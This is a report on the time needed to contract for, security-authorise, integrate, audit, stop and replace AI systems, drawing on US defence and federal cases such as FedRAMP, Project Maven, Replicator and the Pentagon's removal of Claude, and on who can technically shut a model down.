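# How long it takes to put AI systems into operational use, audit them and withdraw them

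## What is being timed: fielding, auditing, stopping and replacing an AI system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is in operational use when an organisation depends on it for real work, rather than demonstrating or piloting it. Reaching that point, called fielding, usually takes months and sometimes years. Stopping the system can take less than a minute, but the organisation may then need months before it can do the same work another way. Armies, hospitals, vehicle makers and AI companies have published durations for parts of this process. The figures differ enormously, probably in good part because people timed different things.

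### The model and the system around it

A model is a file of numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the outputs, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. To use the model, a server loads the file, takes in text or an image and calculates an answer. The file comes with no access to documents, no list of who may see what, and no users.

To use a model, an organisation builds a system around it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records and examined more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found that the distinction between models and systems was often unclear. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters, which are numbers, and its architecture, which specifies the calculation that uses them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs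 and delivers outputs, and the configuration that joins them together. By this definition, the system includes the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator stores and sends with each request, and any database from which software fetches passages for the model to read. For timing purposes, it makes sense to count permissions and trained staff as part of the system too, although Sun and colleagues do not, because these can take longer to change than any of the software.

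Changing an AI model can take far longer than changing other parts of the system. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. But according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a case between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War, Anthropic cannot update its Claude models like conventional software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. A system can also be halted without changing its model. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI got the service back by adding disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may already have been embedded in the model, and disclosures would not remove it.

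### One tool, from contract to removal

Suppose a military logistics command receives 400 long documents a day, mostly shipping notices and maintenance reports, and wants a tool that summarises them. The command and its numbers are invented to show how the steps fit together.

| Step | Duration | Can start once |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 6 months | the command approves the request |
| Security authorisation | 5 months | the command signs the contract |
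| Integration | 3 months | the command signs the contract |
| Audit on real documents | 1 month | integration is complete |
| Writing the training course | 2 months | the command signs the contract |
| Training the first users and switching on | 1 month | authorisation, audit and course are all complete |

The security step ends in an authorisation to operate, a formal decision by a responsible official that the system's security risk is acceptable on a given network. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, summarises White House guidance that federal agencies should have this authorisation before they deploy an AI system. Integration means connecting the model to the data, software, permissions and working habits it needs to do the job. Here that includes the document store, the staff accounts and the rule that a clerk at one depot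 may not read another depot's files. An audit is a structured check against stated criteria by people who did not build the system. One criterion might be that no more than one summary in 200 leaves out a hazardous-goods warning.

The command then chooses a staged release, in which one depot gets the tool first and the other five follow if no fault appears. A year later it installs a newer model, finds the summaries worse and performs a rollback, which returns the running system to an earlier version known to work. Eventually it decides on withdrawal, which means ending use of the system altogether, whether or not something replaces it. The fallback is whatever takes over when the tool stops, which could be an older model, a simple keyword search, or clerks reading the documents themselves.

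Real projects are less orderly, and GAO notes that teams often go back and forth between the four phases it identifies in developing an AI system: design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring. Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, "withdrawal" means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market, while "recall" means getting it back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. The logistics command's final step is therefore closer to a recall than a withdrawal, except that the command is acting on its own system.

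### The clocks

Time to field is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Adding up the table gives 18 months, but three strands of work run side by side after the contract, so the tool reaches its first users sooner:

time to field = 6 + max(5, 3 + 1, 2) + 1 = 12 months

The middle term is the length of the slowest of the three strands, here the security authorisation, so speeding up a step may not shorten the total. If the engineers finish integration in one month instead of three, the first users still wait a year. If the security office cuts its five months to three, the command gains only one month, because integration and audit together take four. The auditors finish a month before the authorisation arrives, so they could repeat their whole audit once without delaying anyone. A second repeat would add a month.

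Exposure time runs from the moment a fault enters use to the moment the faulty system stops:

exposure time = detection + decision + execution

Suppose that on Monday at 9:00 a change to the document store starts cutting off the last page of every file, so the tool's summaries omit that page without warning. A clerk notices on Thursday at 9:00. Her supervisor spends six hours finding out who may order a stop, and an administrator then disables the tool in one minute. The exposure time is 78 hours and one minute, during which the tool produced about 1,300 summaries. Halving the detection time would have cut the exposure by a day and a half, compared with one minute for a switch that worked instantly.

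The six hours are plausible. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026), a catalogue of ways organisations fail to manage AI systems, includes an "authority gap", in which an alarm goes off and nobody has the authority to roll back. It also describes faults whose cause takes weeks to trace because the symptom looks like a bug in a downstream program.

In August 2026, OpenAI set itself deadlines for the first two terms, covering training runs and evaluations of its own models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company designed its automated monitoring to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Total exposure could exceed one hour, because these limits exclude any time before the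 monitor detects the activity and the time the pause itself takes. Both figures are targets, so they are weak evidence of how long a real incident would last.

Disruption time starts when the system stops and ends when the organisation has the function back. In the truncated-page case it could be short, since an engineer only has to undo the change to the document store, but someone must still find and redo the 1,300 bad summaries and any decisions based on them. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* lists this problem as "rollback asymmetry", meaning that restoring the component that produced the errors does not restore the systems that have already used its output.

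Suppose instead that the command has to give up the model permanently and has no approved older version. Installing another model takes ten minutes. Reconnecting it then takes three weeks, testing it four weeks, getting a new authorisation eight weeks and retraining the clerks two weeks. Each step has to wait for the one before, so disruption time is 17 weeks, or 119 days. If the clerks can read 100 of the 400 daily documents by hand in the meantime, about 35,700 go unread. These figures are invented, but Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the Pentagon's removal of Claude, where swapping the model takes minutes but dismantling integrations, passing security reviews and retraining people takes far longer.

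When an organisation falls back on manual work, the length of the disruption depends on what level of service counts as restoring the function. For the command, a manual fallback that handles 100 documents a day may be tolerable in a quiet month but useless in a crisis, so a disruption time means little unless the report also gives the level of service at which the disruption was considered over. A planned withdrawal may cause hardly any disruption, even if it takes a year, because the organisation can keep the old system running until the new one works.

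### Who can switch a model off

The execution term depends on who controls the machine that runs the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes between the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it for others, the end user, and anyone who retrains it or builds software around it, because these are often different people when the model is used.

A supplier-hosted model runs on its maker's servers, so the maker can act for every customer at once. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor usage, limit it, revoke access, update safeguards or discontinue the model. A customer can cut off only its own staff, by cancelling accounts or blocking the service at its firewall. But a maker can also take away a model its customers still need. Customers lost Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 this way for a time in June 2026.

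Self-hosting, where the model runs on the user's own servers, removes that possibility, but it also removes the maker's ability to stop the model in an emergency. Pentagon officials had argued that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model once the department has deployed it, and cannot see the department's prompts. Anthropic's usage policy still applied as a contract, but the company had no technical means to enforce it. In practice the servers may belong to a cloud company or a defence contractor, in which case it matters who has administrator access.

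Disconnected devices delay a stop, which is complete only when the last device has received the order. If the logistics command puts its tool on 40 tablets aboard supply ships, head office can send the order to stop in a minute. But if the last ship reaches port three weeks later, exposure time on that ship grows from about three days to more than 24.

Withdrawal is hardest when a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) are published online for anyone to download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe such releases as irreversible, since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Sites that distribute the file can take it down, which stops casual users, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) there is no way to roll back all existing copies. Repairs are also harder,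 because a host can give every customer a fix at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish one and hope that people install it. An organisation can still switch off its own copy, as it can with any self-hosted model.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | What the maker can still do | When the stop is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's servers | The maker for everyone, each customer for itself | Limit, suspend, repair or replace it | When the servers stop answering |
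| User's own servers | The user, or the contractor running them | Offer a new version | When the operator has stopped every running copy |
| Disconnected devices | Whoever holds each device | Offer a new version for the next connection | When the order reaches the last device |
| Anywhere, from published weights | Each holder, for that copy | Stop distributing it, publish a fix | Never, for all copies together |

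### How to compare quoted durations

The invented tool took 12 months from approved request to first users. Its supplier, counting from the signed contract, could truthfully advertise six months. If the other five depots needed another six months, a commander waiting for full use would count 18 months. Someone writing a press release might count from the announcement and get a different number.

Published figures also measure different things. Senior officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that contracts under the standard federal rules can take two years to award. That figure describes slow cases as officials remember them, and it covers only the time before the award, not the time until anyone uses what was bought. The US District Court for the Northern District of California mentions an 18-month vetting process before Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance,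 which applies to the company rather than to any particular system. Adding or averaging the two figures would therefore be meaningless.

Figures for stopping an AI system can also refer to different things. After the president ordered agencies to drop Anthropic's products on 27 February 2026, the government's personnel office announced that it had blocked Claude with immediate effect, while a Pentagon memorandum of 5 March allowed 180 days for removal. Neither measures disruption time. The first describes cutting off access, and the second is a deadline for clearing products out of every system and network, which is weak evidence of how long that work takes.

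Fielding times also leave out projects that never reach their users. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired SoKat, software that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking, in January 2023 without ever putting it into production, according to GAO. An average over fielded systems therefore makes fielding look more certain than it is.

Each duration needs a start event, an end event and the name of the person or body that measured it, along with a label marking it as a measurement, a target, a legal limit or an estimate. Two durations are comparable only if they start and end with the same events. If one covers a longer period and the dates are known, it can be shortened to the part the two share. Working days need converting to calendar days, and hours of effort need separating from waiting time. An audit that takes one week of work may take three months if the auditors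 spend the rest of it waiting for access.

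## Getting permission: contracts and security authorisation

Before an organisation can run an AI system it has chosen, someone has to agree to pay for it and someone has to accept its security risk. In the US government these are different people. A contracting officer signs the contract, and an authorising official, often a general or a civilian of similar rank, signs the authorisation to operate. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a Georgetown University Center for Security and Emerging Technology study of defence authorisations, explains that the Pentagon separates the two roles so that pressure over cost and schedule does not override security. The separation also means that nobody is responsible for the total wait.

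| Step | What it produces | Who decides or signs |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A description of the job and of the performance the buyer wants | The office that needs the system |
| Market research | A picture of what vendors offer, and a choice of contract route | The same office, with contracting staff |
| Contract | A price, rights over data, and the vendor's duties, including any testing | The contracting officer |
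| Security assessment | Evidence on whether the safeguards exist and work | Government assessors or an outside firm |
| Authorisation to operate | A signed acceptance of the remaining risk, usually with an expiry date | The authorising official |

Gaps in an early step tend to cause problems in a later one. Carroll cites a 2021 GAO review of five weapon programmes. Three had awarded contracts that omitted the requirements of the cybersecurity process and included little more than an instruction to be "cyber resilient". A contractor in that position learns halfway through the work what the authorising official wants, and the programme then has to change the contract and the schedule.

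### How long a contract takes

For its April 2026 review, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. GAO analysed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials who worked on them. It chose the 13 acquisitions for variety, so they cannot be used to estimate a government-wide average, and its figures for contract time come from the interviews.

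The Veterans Affairs officials who said that a contract can take two years to award blamed market research requirements and a contract approval process that can last up to a year. That approval is a purchasing step, not a security one. The year therefore falls inside the two years, while the security authorisation usually comes on top. If the invented logistics command waited 24 months for its contract instead of six, its first users would get the tool after two and a half years:

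time to field = 24 + max(5, 3 + 1, 2) + 1 = 30 months

A team at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) avoided this wait by using an existing contract. It wanted a generative AI tool to help local communities write plans for reducing damage from natural disasters, and a new contract would have made it miss its deadlines. The existing contract limited the AI terms the team could add. The team told GAO that, as a result, it could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award to improve its planning features. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026, but GAO does not say why.

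The Pentagon made a similar trade-off with Maven, a programme that uses AI to find potential targets in satellite and aerial images. It first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get the technology as quickly as possible. Officials later found they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries the programme needed, and they are now adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. Another FEMA team, which used AI to assess building damage from aerial images, could not share the results with federal and state partners because it had not obtained certain data rights when the contract was awarded.

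### What each contract route gives up

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard purchasing rules. An agency can write terms for its own AI system in a new contract under these rules, but this route takes the longest. It can also place an order under an existing contract, such as those in GSA's catalogue of approved vendors, where GSA has already settled many of the terms and prices. Some agencies can use an "other transaction" agreement, which is largely exempt from the Regulation. The Pentagon may use these for research, prototypes and follow-on production, and in July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies.

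| Route | Speed | What the buyer may give up |
|---|---|---|
| New contract | Up to two years to award, by Veterans Affairs officials' account | Time, and perhaps a newer product |
| Existing contract | Faster, because prices and many terms are ready | Freedom to add terms, such as testing after the award |
| Other transaction agreement | Potentially faster, with more room to negotiate | Some accountability and transparency |

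The table gives a duration only for the new contract because GAO did not measure the others. GAO considers it too soon to tell which approach works best. Sometimes an agency skips the requirements step. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance and received with it a chatbot that the vendor had offered unprompted. This is probably the fastest way to acquire AI, but it means nobody has written down how well the chatbot has to perform.

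A buyer can make up for some of what it loses by taking a fast route if it tests products before committing to them. Maven officials now award small contracts to several vendors and try their products before making larger purchases. This adds time at the start, but the buyer can still decide not to buy more if a product performs poorly.

### Security authorisation, step by step

Federal law requires agencies to protect their information systems, which they do through a procedure called the Risk Management Framework. Carroll explains how it works at the Pentagon using the example of an imaginary programme manager who wants to field a swarm of drones. The logistics command's summarising tool would go through the same steps.

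The command first has to find an authorising official who has authority over its kind of mission and time to take the case. No central directory lists these officials. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, each covering an area such as aircraft, finance or logistics. At least one programme at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, faced a queue of more than a year at this stage. The command then needs the official's own templates and instructions, which may be on a website that its staff do not have permission to open.

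Next, the command categorises the system by how sensitive its information is. Shipping notices might be unclassified but still need protection, which would put the tool at "impact level" 4 or 5. Level 5 applies to "national security systems", and officials disagree about what counts as one. Experienced managers often choose level 5 even when they may not need it, because moving up halfway through is more disruptive than starting there.

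The category determines which controls apply. Controls are individual safeguards, such as a rule on who may log in or a record of every change to the software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes federal technical standards, lists more than 1,000 controls and expects each organisation to select those that suit its mission. Most military systems end up with several hundred. Some authorising officials accept a short list of critical controls at first, but others want all the controls in place before they sign.

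The command and its contractor then put the controls in place and upload evidence for each. A platform that the government has already authorised can satisfy more than 80% of the controls for software designed to run on it. Assessors check the remaining controls by reading documents, interviewing staff or inspecting the system. AI complicates this step because an assessor may ask for a standard document that makes no sense for a trained model.

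Finally, the authorising official accepts the risk or sends the package back. An outside firm can do the assessment, but only a government official can accept the risk. One official with a handful of staff may be responsible for hundreds of systems, so a finished package can wait for months. The authorisation lasts up to three years, or sometimes only one if the programme's funding isn't guaranteed for longer. It covers security rather than accuracy, so the tool's summaries could still be wrong.

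### How long defence authorisations take

There is no reliable average for how long authorisation takes at the Pentagon. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories and found no benchmark for the whole process or any stage of it. One difficulty is that programme managers start counting at the contract award, contractors when they receive clear requirements, and authorising officials when a complete package reaches them. Suppose a command signs a contract on 1 January, the contractor gets clear requirements on 1 May, the package is complete on 1 October and the official signs on 1 December. The programme manager could truthfully report 11 months, the contractor seven and the official two.

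The most detailed figures in Carroll's study come from a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects across several federal organisations. The longest took 36 months. More than half lost time waiting for login credentials or access to a portal, and respondents named unclear or inaccessible expectations as one cause of delay in projects that ran past a year. The sample is small and from one firm, but the results fit Carroll's wider finding that programmes seeking their first authorisation lose most time in the first half of the process, before anyone assesses the system.

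An Agriculture Department official said that an authorisation to operate (ATO) took an average of 210 days across the federal government, and that his own department had managed it in as little as two months, according to MeriTalk's *OMB, NIST Push Changes to Speed ATO Approvals Across Agencies*. The average is hard to interpret because there is no common start point. Claims of much shorter times, such as "ATO in a day", nearly always describe programmes that already had an authorising official, an approved platform and automated evidence. Continuous authorisation lets approved teams release updates without a new decision each time, but it does not shorten the first approval.

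A system that handles the most closely guarded intelligence, known as Sensitive Compartmented Information, needs an additional authorisation from the intelligence agencies, so a military system that draws on raw intelligence may need two. Carroll suggests that the intelligence agencies' authorisation can be faster because a programme deals with one authorising organisation and one process, but she doesn't say how long it takes.

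### FedRAMP before and after 20x

GSA's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has published better figures. It reviews a cloud service once so that many agencies can use the result, but it covers only unclassified information. On its traditional route, Rev5, a provider had to assemble a package of hundreds or thousands of pages, hire an outside assessor and persuade an agency to sponsor the service by granting its first authorisation. FedRAMP began its final review only after these steps.

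FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that in late 2024 its final review was taking more than a year, sometimes almost two, and that a new provider could expect the whole process to take two to three years if it found a sponsor at all. Nearly 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP had planned to complete 50 that year. According to FedRAMP (2025), a typical review took less than five weeks by July 2025 and less than 30 days by September.

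GSA (2025) announced in August that FedRAMP authorisations now took about five weeks instead of over a year. The five weeks exclude everything that happens before FedRAMP receives a package. FedRAMP attributes the improvement to moving nearly all its staff onto the backlog and narrowing the final review. Reviewers had previously tried to eliminate all risk, but its board now had them check only that agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk. GSA also presented 20x, the redesigned route that FedRAMP announced in March 2025, as part of the reason, but the 20x pilot had approved only four services by then, while FedRAMP as a whole had reached 114 authorisations for the fiscal year.

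The 20x route removes the need for a sponsor and replaces much of the written package with "key security indicators", which are outcomes that a provider demonstrates, with automatic checks where possible. According to FedRAMP, the pilot for moderate-risk services opened on 18 November 2025 and produced its first authorisations 108 days later, on 6 March 2026. A provider that applied after the opening day waited less time. However, these applicants were unusually well prepared. FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026) reports that the first three had already succeeded in an earlier pilot and that each received five to six hours with FedRAMP's leaders before submitting.

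*Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization* (Nazzaro, 2025) reported on 19 November 2025 that FedRAMP had given priority to Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. FedRAMP's official listing, *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, dates the product's low-level certification to 1 February 2026, 74 days after that report. According to FedRAMP, providers had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months to qualify for priority, so the 74 days exclude any security work Perplexity had done earlier.

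Perplexity later became the first company to earn a full 20x certification at Class C, the new name for the moderate level. Applications for that class opened on 31 August 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP (2026) announced the certification on 2 November, so Perplexity was certified at most 63 days after applications opened.

FedRAMP now aims to make an initial decision within 30 days of receiving an application, although its *Get Certified* describes this as an internal goal, not a guarantee. The outside assessment may now take longer than the review that follows it. The *2026 FedRAMP Assessment* by Lazarus Alliance, which sells such assessments, reports a median of 42 business days, or about two months, from kickoff to draft report, based on the firm's own small sample of 12 assessments. The review could slow down again. Nearly 100 products had entered the 20x process by November 2026, according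 to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, and a year earlier FedRAMP had called hiring and keeping qualified staff its biggest risk.

Even when a product has a FedRAMP certificate, an agency official must authorise its use before the agency can switch it on. FedTech reports that, as of May 2026, most agencies had not yet reviewed a FedRAMP 20x package. How much time the certificate saves therefore depends on how readily the official accepts a security assessment done by others.

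### Why agencies repeat each other's work

Reciprocity means accepting another organisation's security assessment or authorisation. It works reasonably well for unclassified cloud services. In fiscal year 2025, FedRAMP counted 350 new cases of agencies reusing an existing authorisation, compared with 131 authorisations on the traditional route. Since late 2022, federal law has required agencies to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate.

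But reusing an authorisation rarely means copying the decision. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023) notes that military officials have to grant their own system-level authorisation even when the underlying cloud service already has one. This makes sense because an authorisation covers particular people using particular technology for a particular mission. If a military hospital wanted to handle patient records with the logistics command's tool, the software would be identical, but the users, the data and the damage from a leak would differ.

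Inside the Pentagon, reciprocity often fails even when the uses are similar. Carroll found that authorising officials ask for different controls and paperwork, so a package that the Air Force accepts may not satisfy the Army. Programmes cannot search each other's records to find a package worth reusing. If they hear of one, the original official must approve access manually, and then someone must work out which parts still apply. The second official also has little reason to accept a package, since a breach would count against them but a delay would not. Many programmes give up and start a new package. A tool that the Army, Navy and Air Force all want, and that also handles compartmented intelligence, could need four authorisations.

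In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, complained that one part of the Pentagon rarely accepted components that another had approved, so each programme built its own infrastructure. In the Department of Defense's *Primary Recommendation B3*, the board proposed a mechanism for reciprocity within and between the services. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires mandatory timelines for authorising officials who handle cloud-hosted systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Carroll adds that the act provides for appeals and written reasons for delays but does not bind the intelligence agencies.

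### Needless delay or useful check?

Critics of the process argue that the wait is dangerous. Hunt (2025) complains in *The Pentagon’s software approval process is broken. Here’s how to fix it* that soldiers often wait months or even years for software they badly need. A former intelligence officer quoted by Carroll believed that civilians had died because fixes for known faults were still awaiting authorisation. That is one person's judgement about the cause, but the mechanism is plausible, because the faulty version stays in use for as long as the fix waits for approval.

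Much of the wait also seems to involve no security work. Some of it is spent waiting for portal passwords, and Carroll describes assessors asking cloud services for documents about physical hardware that don't apply to them. The law may not be the main obstacle either. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, concluded that urgent purchases needed no change in the law and that overly cautious officials were underusing the flexibility they already had. The Pentagon's chief information officer says an overhaul of security authorisation is under way, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*.

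FedRAMP's recovery is probably the best evidence for the critics, since moving staff and narrowing the review cut approval times from more than a year to about a month. But FedRAMP did not compare security incidents before and after the change, so it is hard to know how much of the time saved had been spent queueing and how much on scrutiny that found problems. Slow approval can also lead people to bypass the process. Some agencies told GAO that they were using cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation (*Cloud Security*, 2024).

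There is less evidence that the checks catch real faults, but there is some. Agencies have reported that cloud providers often submit incomplete documentation. This could mean that safeguards are missing, although Carroll points out that unclear instructions could produce the same result. In July 2026 FedRAMP sent an emergency test message to the security contacts of certified services. FedRAMP said the vast majority answered quickly, which implies that a few were slow or silent. An unanswered security inbox is a weakness because a warning about an attack would go unread. But this test came after certification, so it supports repeated checks more than a long wait beforehand.

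Contract review can also catch expensive mistakes that a hurried buyer might discover only after coming to depend on the software. Army officials told GAO that they had received proposals to license targeting AI for a new infantry vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet. They rejected the price and are looking for a cheaper licence.

The Defense Innovation Board has recommended that the Pentagon drop compliance checks before authorisation. Carroll wants most of the process to move much faster but disagrees with dropping these checks, arguing that no fine can undo the loss of sensitive data from a system that nobody assessed. She proposes that officials check a short published list of critical controls before a system is used, then test it continually with automated attacks. Other parts of the military would accept the result by default,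 except for systems such as nuclear command and control.

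## Connecting the system to existing data, software and work

Once an organisation has a contract and a security authorisation to run an AI system, it still has to connect the system to its data and software. In 2017 Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel working on one of the Pentagon's first attempts to use AI on the battlefield, described an algorithm as about 75 lines of Python code inside a larger container of software and hardware, according to the Department of Defense. The count leaves out training the model, but it gives an idea of how much engineers have to build around an algorithm.

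### The tasks and their order

The invented logistics command spent three months on integration. Split into weeks, again with invented figures, the work might look like this:

| Task | Duration | Can start once |
|---|---|---|
| Getting permission to read the document store | 5 weeks | the command signs the contract |
| Building the connection to the store and the staff accounts | 4 weeks | permission arrives |
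| Installing servers | 8 weeks | the command signs the contract |
| Rewriting the clerks' procedures | 4 weeks | the command signs the contract |
| Trial of the whole system on site | 4 weeks | connection, servers and procedures are ready |

integration = max(5 + 4, 8, 4) + 4 = 13 weeks

If the servers arrive two weeks late, the command loses only one week. If the office that owns the documents takes nine weeks to give permission instead of five, integration takes 17 weeks, which uses up the spare month before the security authorisation arrives. Renting a supplier-hosted model would remove the servers from the schedule but save no time, because the data strand would still take nine weeks.

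Data may need converting before an AI system can use it, even when the team has permission to read it. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a study of how the US armed services buy AI, discusses a January 2026 order that gave every part of the Pentagon 30 days to hand over a catalogue of its data. Courtney thinks this solves the problem of finding data. But if the Army wants to adapt a Navy model trained on sonar recordings, it has to retrain the model on its own data, which may have different labels, formats and access rules. The retraining stalls until someone resolves any differences. Even when the Army can use a model as it is, its testers may have to reformat their own data before they can check the model independently.

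Older software limits what a connection to it can do. If the command's document store can only export files overnight, clerks will get their summaries a day late, however fast the model is. The connection also has to preserve each depot's access rules. An engineer who copies everything into a new database to save time may lose them.

Computing capacity includes the network as well as the servers. Courtney describes the Army replacing its field network while building a central platform for AI models, so engineers are connecting the platform to a network that is still changing. The Army also needs separate security assessments for its office network and for devices in the field. A tool that works at headquarters may therefore need another assessment before soldiers in the field can use it.

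Managers can draft new working procedures as soon as they sign the contract, but the trial will probably change them. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a clerk reads the system's summary before or after the original document, and who corrects a bad summary. Staff can also write most of a training course early, but users need to practise on the connected system and fit that practice around their ordinary jobs.

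Tasks planned to run at the same time may have to be done one after the other if they need the same person. If the command has only one engineer to install the servers and build the connection, and both jobs are full-time work, the two jobs take 12 weeks in total and integration takes 16. Officials buying software to detect attacks on computer networks told GAO that a shortage of data scientists and cybersecurity experts had delayed their work.

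### Project Maven's first eight months

Cukor was working on Project Maven, which began on 26 April 2017 with a memo from Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary. Work wanted software that could pick out objects in drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State, because analysts were struggling with the volume of footage. In the memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017), he told the team to label data, obtain algorithms and find computing capacity, and to integrate the results into existing military programmes in 90-day sprints.

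Project Maven's team started with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Congress funded the project within two months, and the military first used the system on a battlefield in December 2017, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. That was seven to eight months after the founding memo.

Several things made this easier than most defence projects. The drones, cameras and analysts were already in place, and the team could pair its algorithms with Minotaur, an existing military tool. The job was narrow, initially covering 38 classes of object. Work also had the team report to him directly every month, which presumably helped when another office was slow to cooperate.

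Trajectory Magazine puts the first version's accuracy at about 80% a week after the combat trials began. A tool that is wrong one time in five can still help an analyst who is watching the video anyway, but it would be a poor basis for acting without an analyst. The eight months are therefore the time it took to field a rough aid for a small number of uses, and are little help in estimating how long a dependable system would have taken.

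### How the Maven Smart System spread

Getting from there to general use took much longer. Google, Maven's original technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests by its employees. Palantir took over and built the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that draws on more than 150 data sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform with technology companies through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* presents this work as a success for cooperation between soldiers and engineers. The first exercise took place in late 2020, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System*.

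By March 2026, a little over five years after the first exercise, every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs military operations in a region or field) had the system. That is the date of the Tom's Hardware report, so they may all have had it somewhat earlier.

Most of the growth in Maven's users between March 2024 and May 2025 came after January 2025. The system had more than 20,000 active users in May 2025, more than twice as many as in January and more than four times as many as in March 2024, according to Today Headline's *Pentagon boosts budget for Palantir’s AI software*. This implies around 5,000 in March 2024. The Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion a year later, so the number of licences was probably one of the limits on use. Palantir's chief technology officer told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens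 of thousands" of users, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). He may have been counting accounts rather than active users, or speaking late in the year.

The Marine Corps followed in August 2025, when it gave dozens of units training and access to Maven, but its licence covered only certain commands and the military's secret-level network. A new licence from 1 October 2026 lets every Marine command, including the reserves, use the system on any network where its members have authorised access. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that about 5,500 Marines used it in the month before an August training summit.

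For the Marines, 14 months passed between limited and general access, and they were already using the model throughout. General access changed the licence and the networks it covered, but it still leaves work for each unit. The Marine Corps is encouraging every command to appoint someone to lead the introduction of Maven and has yet to publish its implementation plan. Marines already file their situation reports through a Maven application instead of by hand.

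A platform of this size can also reduce the number of separate systems to connect. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate IT systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Staff no longer have to switch between them, and engineers have fewer old connections to maintain. But more work now depends on one platform, which includes Anthropic's Claude, a model the Pentagon has ordered removed.

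### Replicator: drones first, software later

The Pentagon announced Replicator on 28 August 2023, aiming to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and vessels within two years. According to Janes, the first systems arrived in May 2024, eight to nine months after the announcement. This is close to Maven's time to first use, and for a similar reason, since Replicator began partly with existing products such as the Switchblade 600, a small drone that circles until it finds a target to strike.

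Fifteen months later the programme had missed its target. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former defence official who said the military had fielded hundreds of systems by the summer of 2025. T.S. Allen, who directed this part of Replicator until shortly before the deadline, gave the same rough figure and said thousands more were on contract. He considered this a success because some Army units that had no modern drones had since received some. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025), so the size of the shortfall is not public.

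Accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. Responsible Statecraft, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes technical faults and trouble connecting the drones to existing command systems. An opinion piece in Defense One (2026) adds that the drones were too expensive and too slow to manufacture, and that many proposed systems were unfinished or only concepts. Slow manufacture would explain the missing drones even without software problems. Integration matters more for whether a commander could have used thousands of them together.

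Aditi Kumar, who helped run Replicator as a senior official at the Defense Innovation Unit, later said that thousands of pieces of hardware would not have been much help to a commander who had to coordinate them. She was speaking at an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). Her team therefore spent much of its money on data libraries, on software for command and autonomy, and on increasingly complex tests that combined them.

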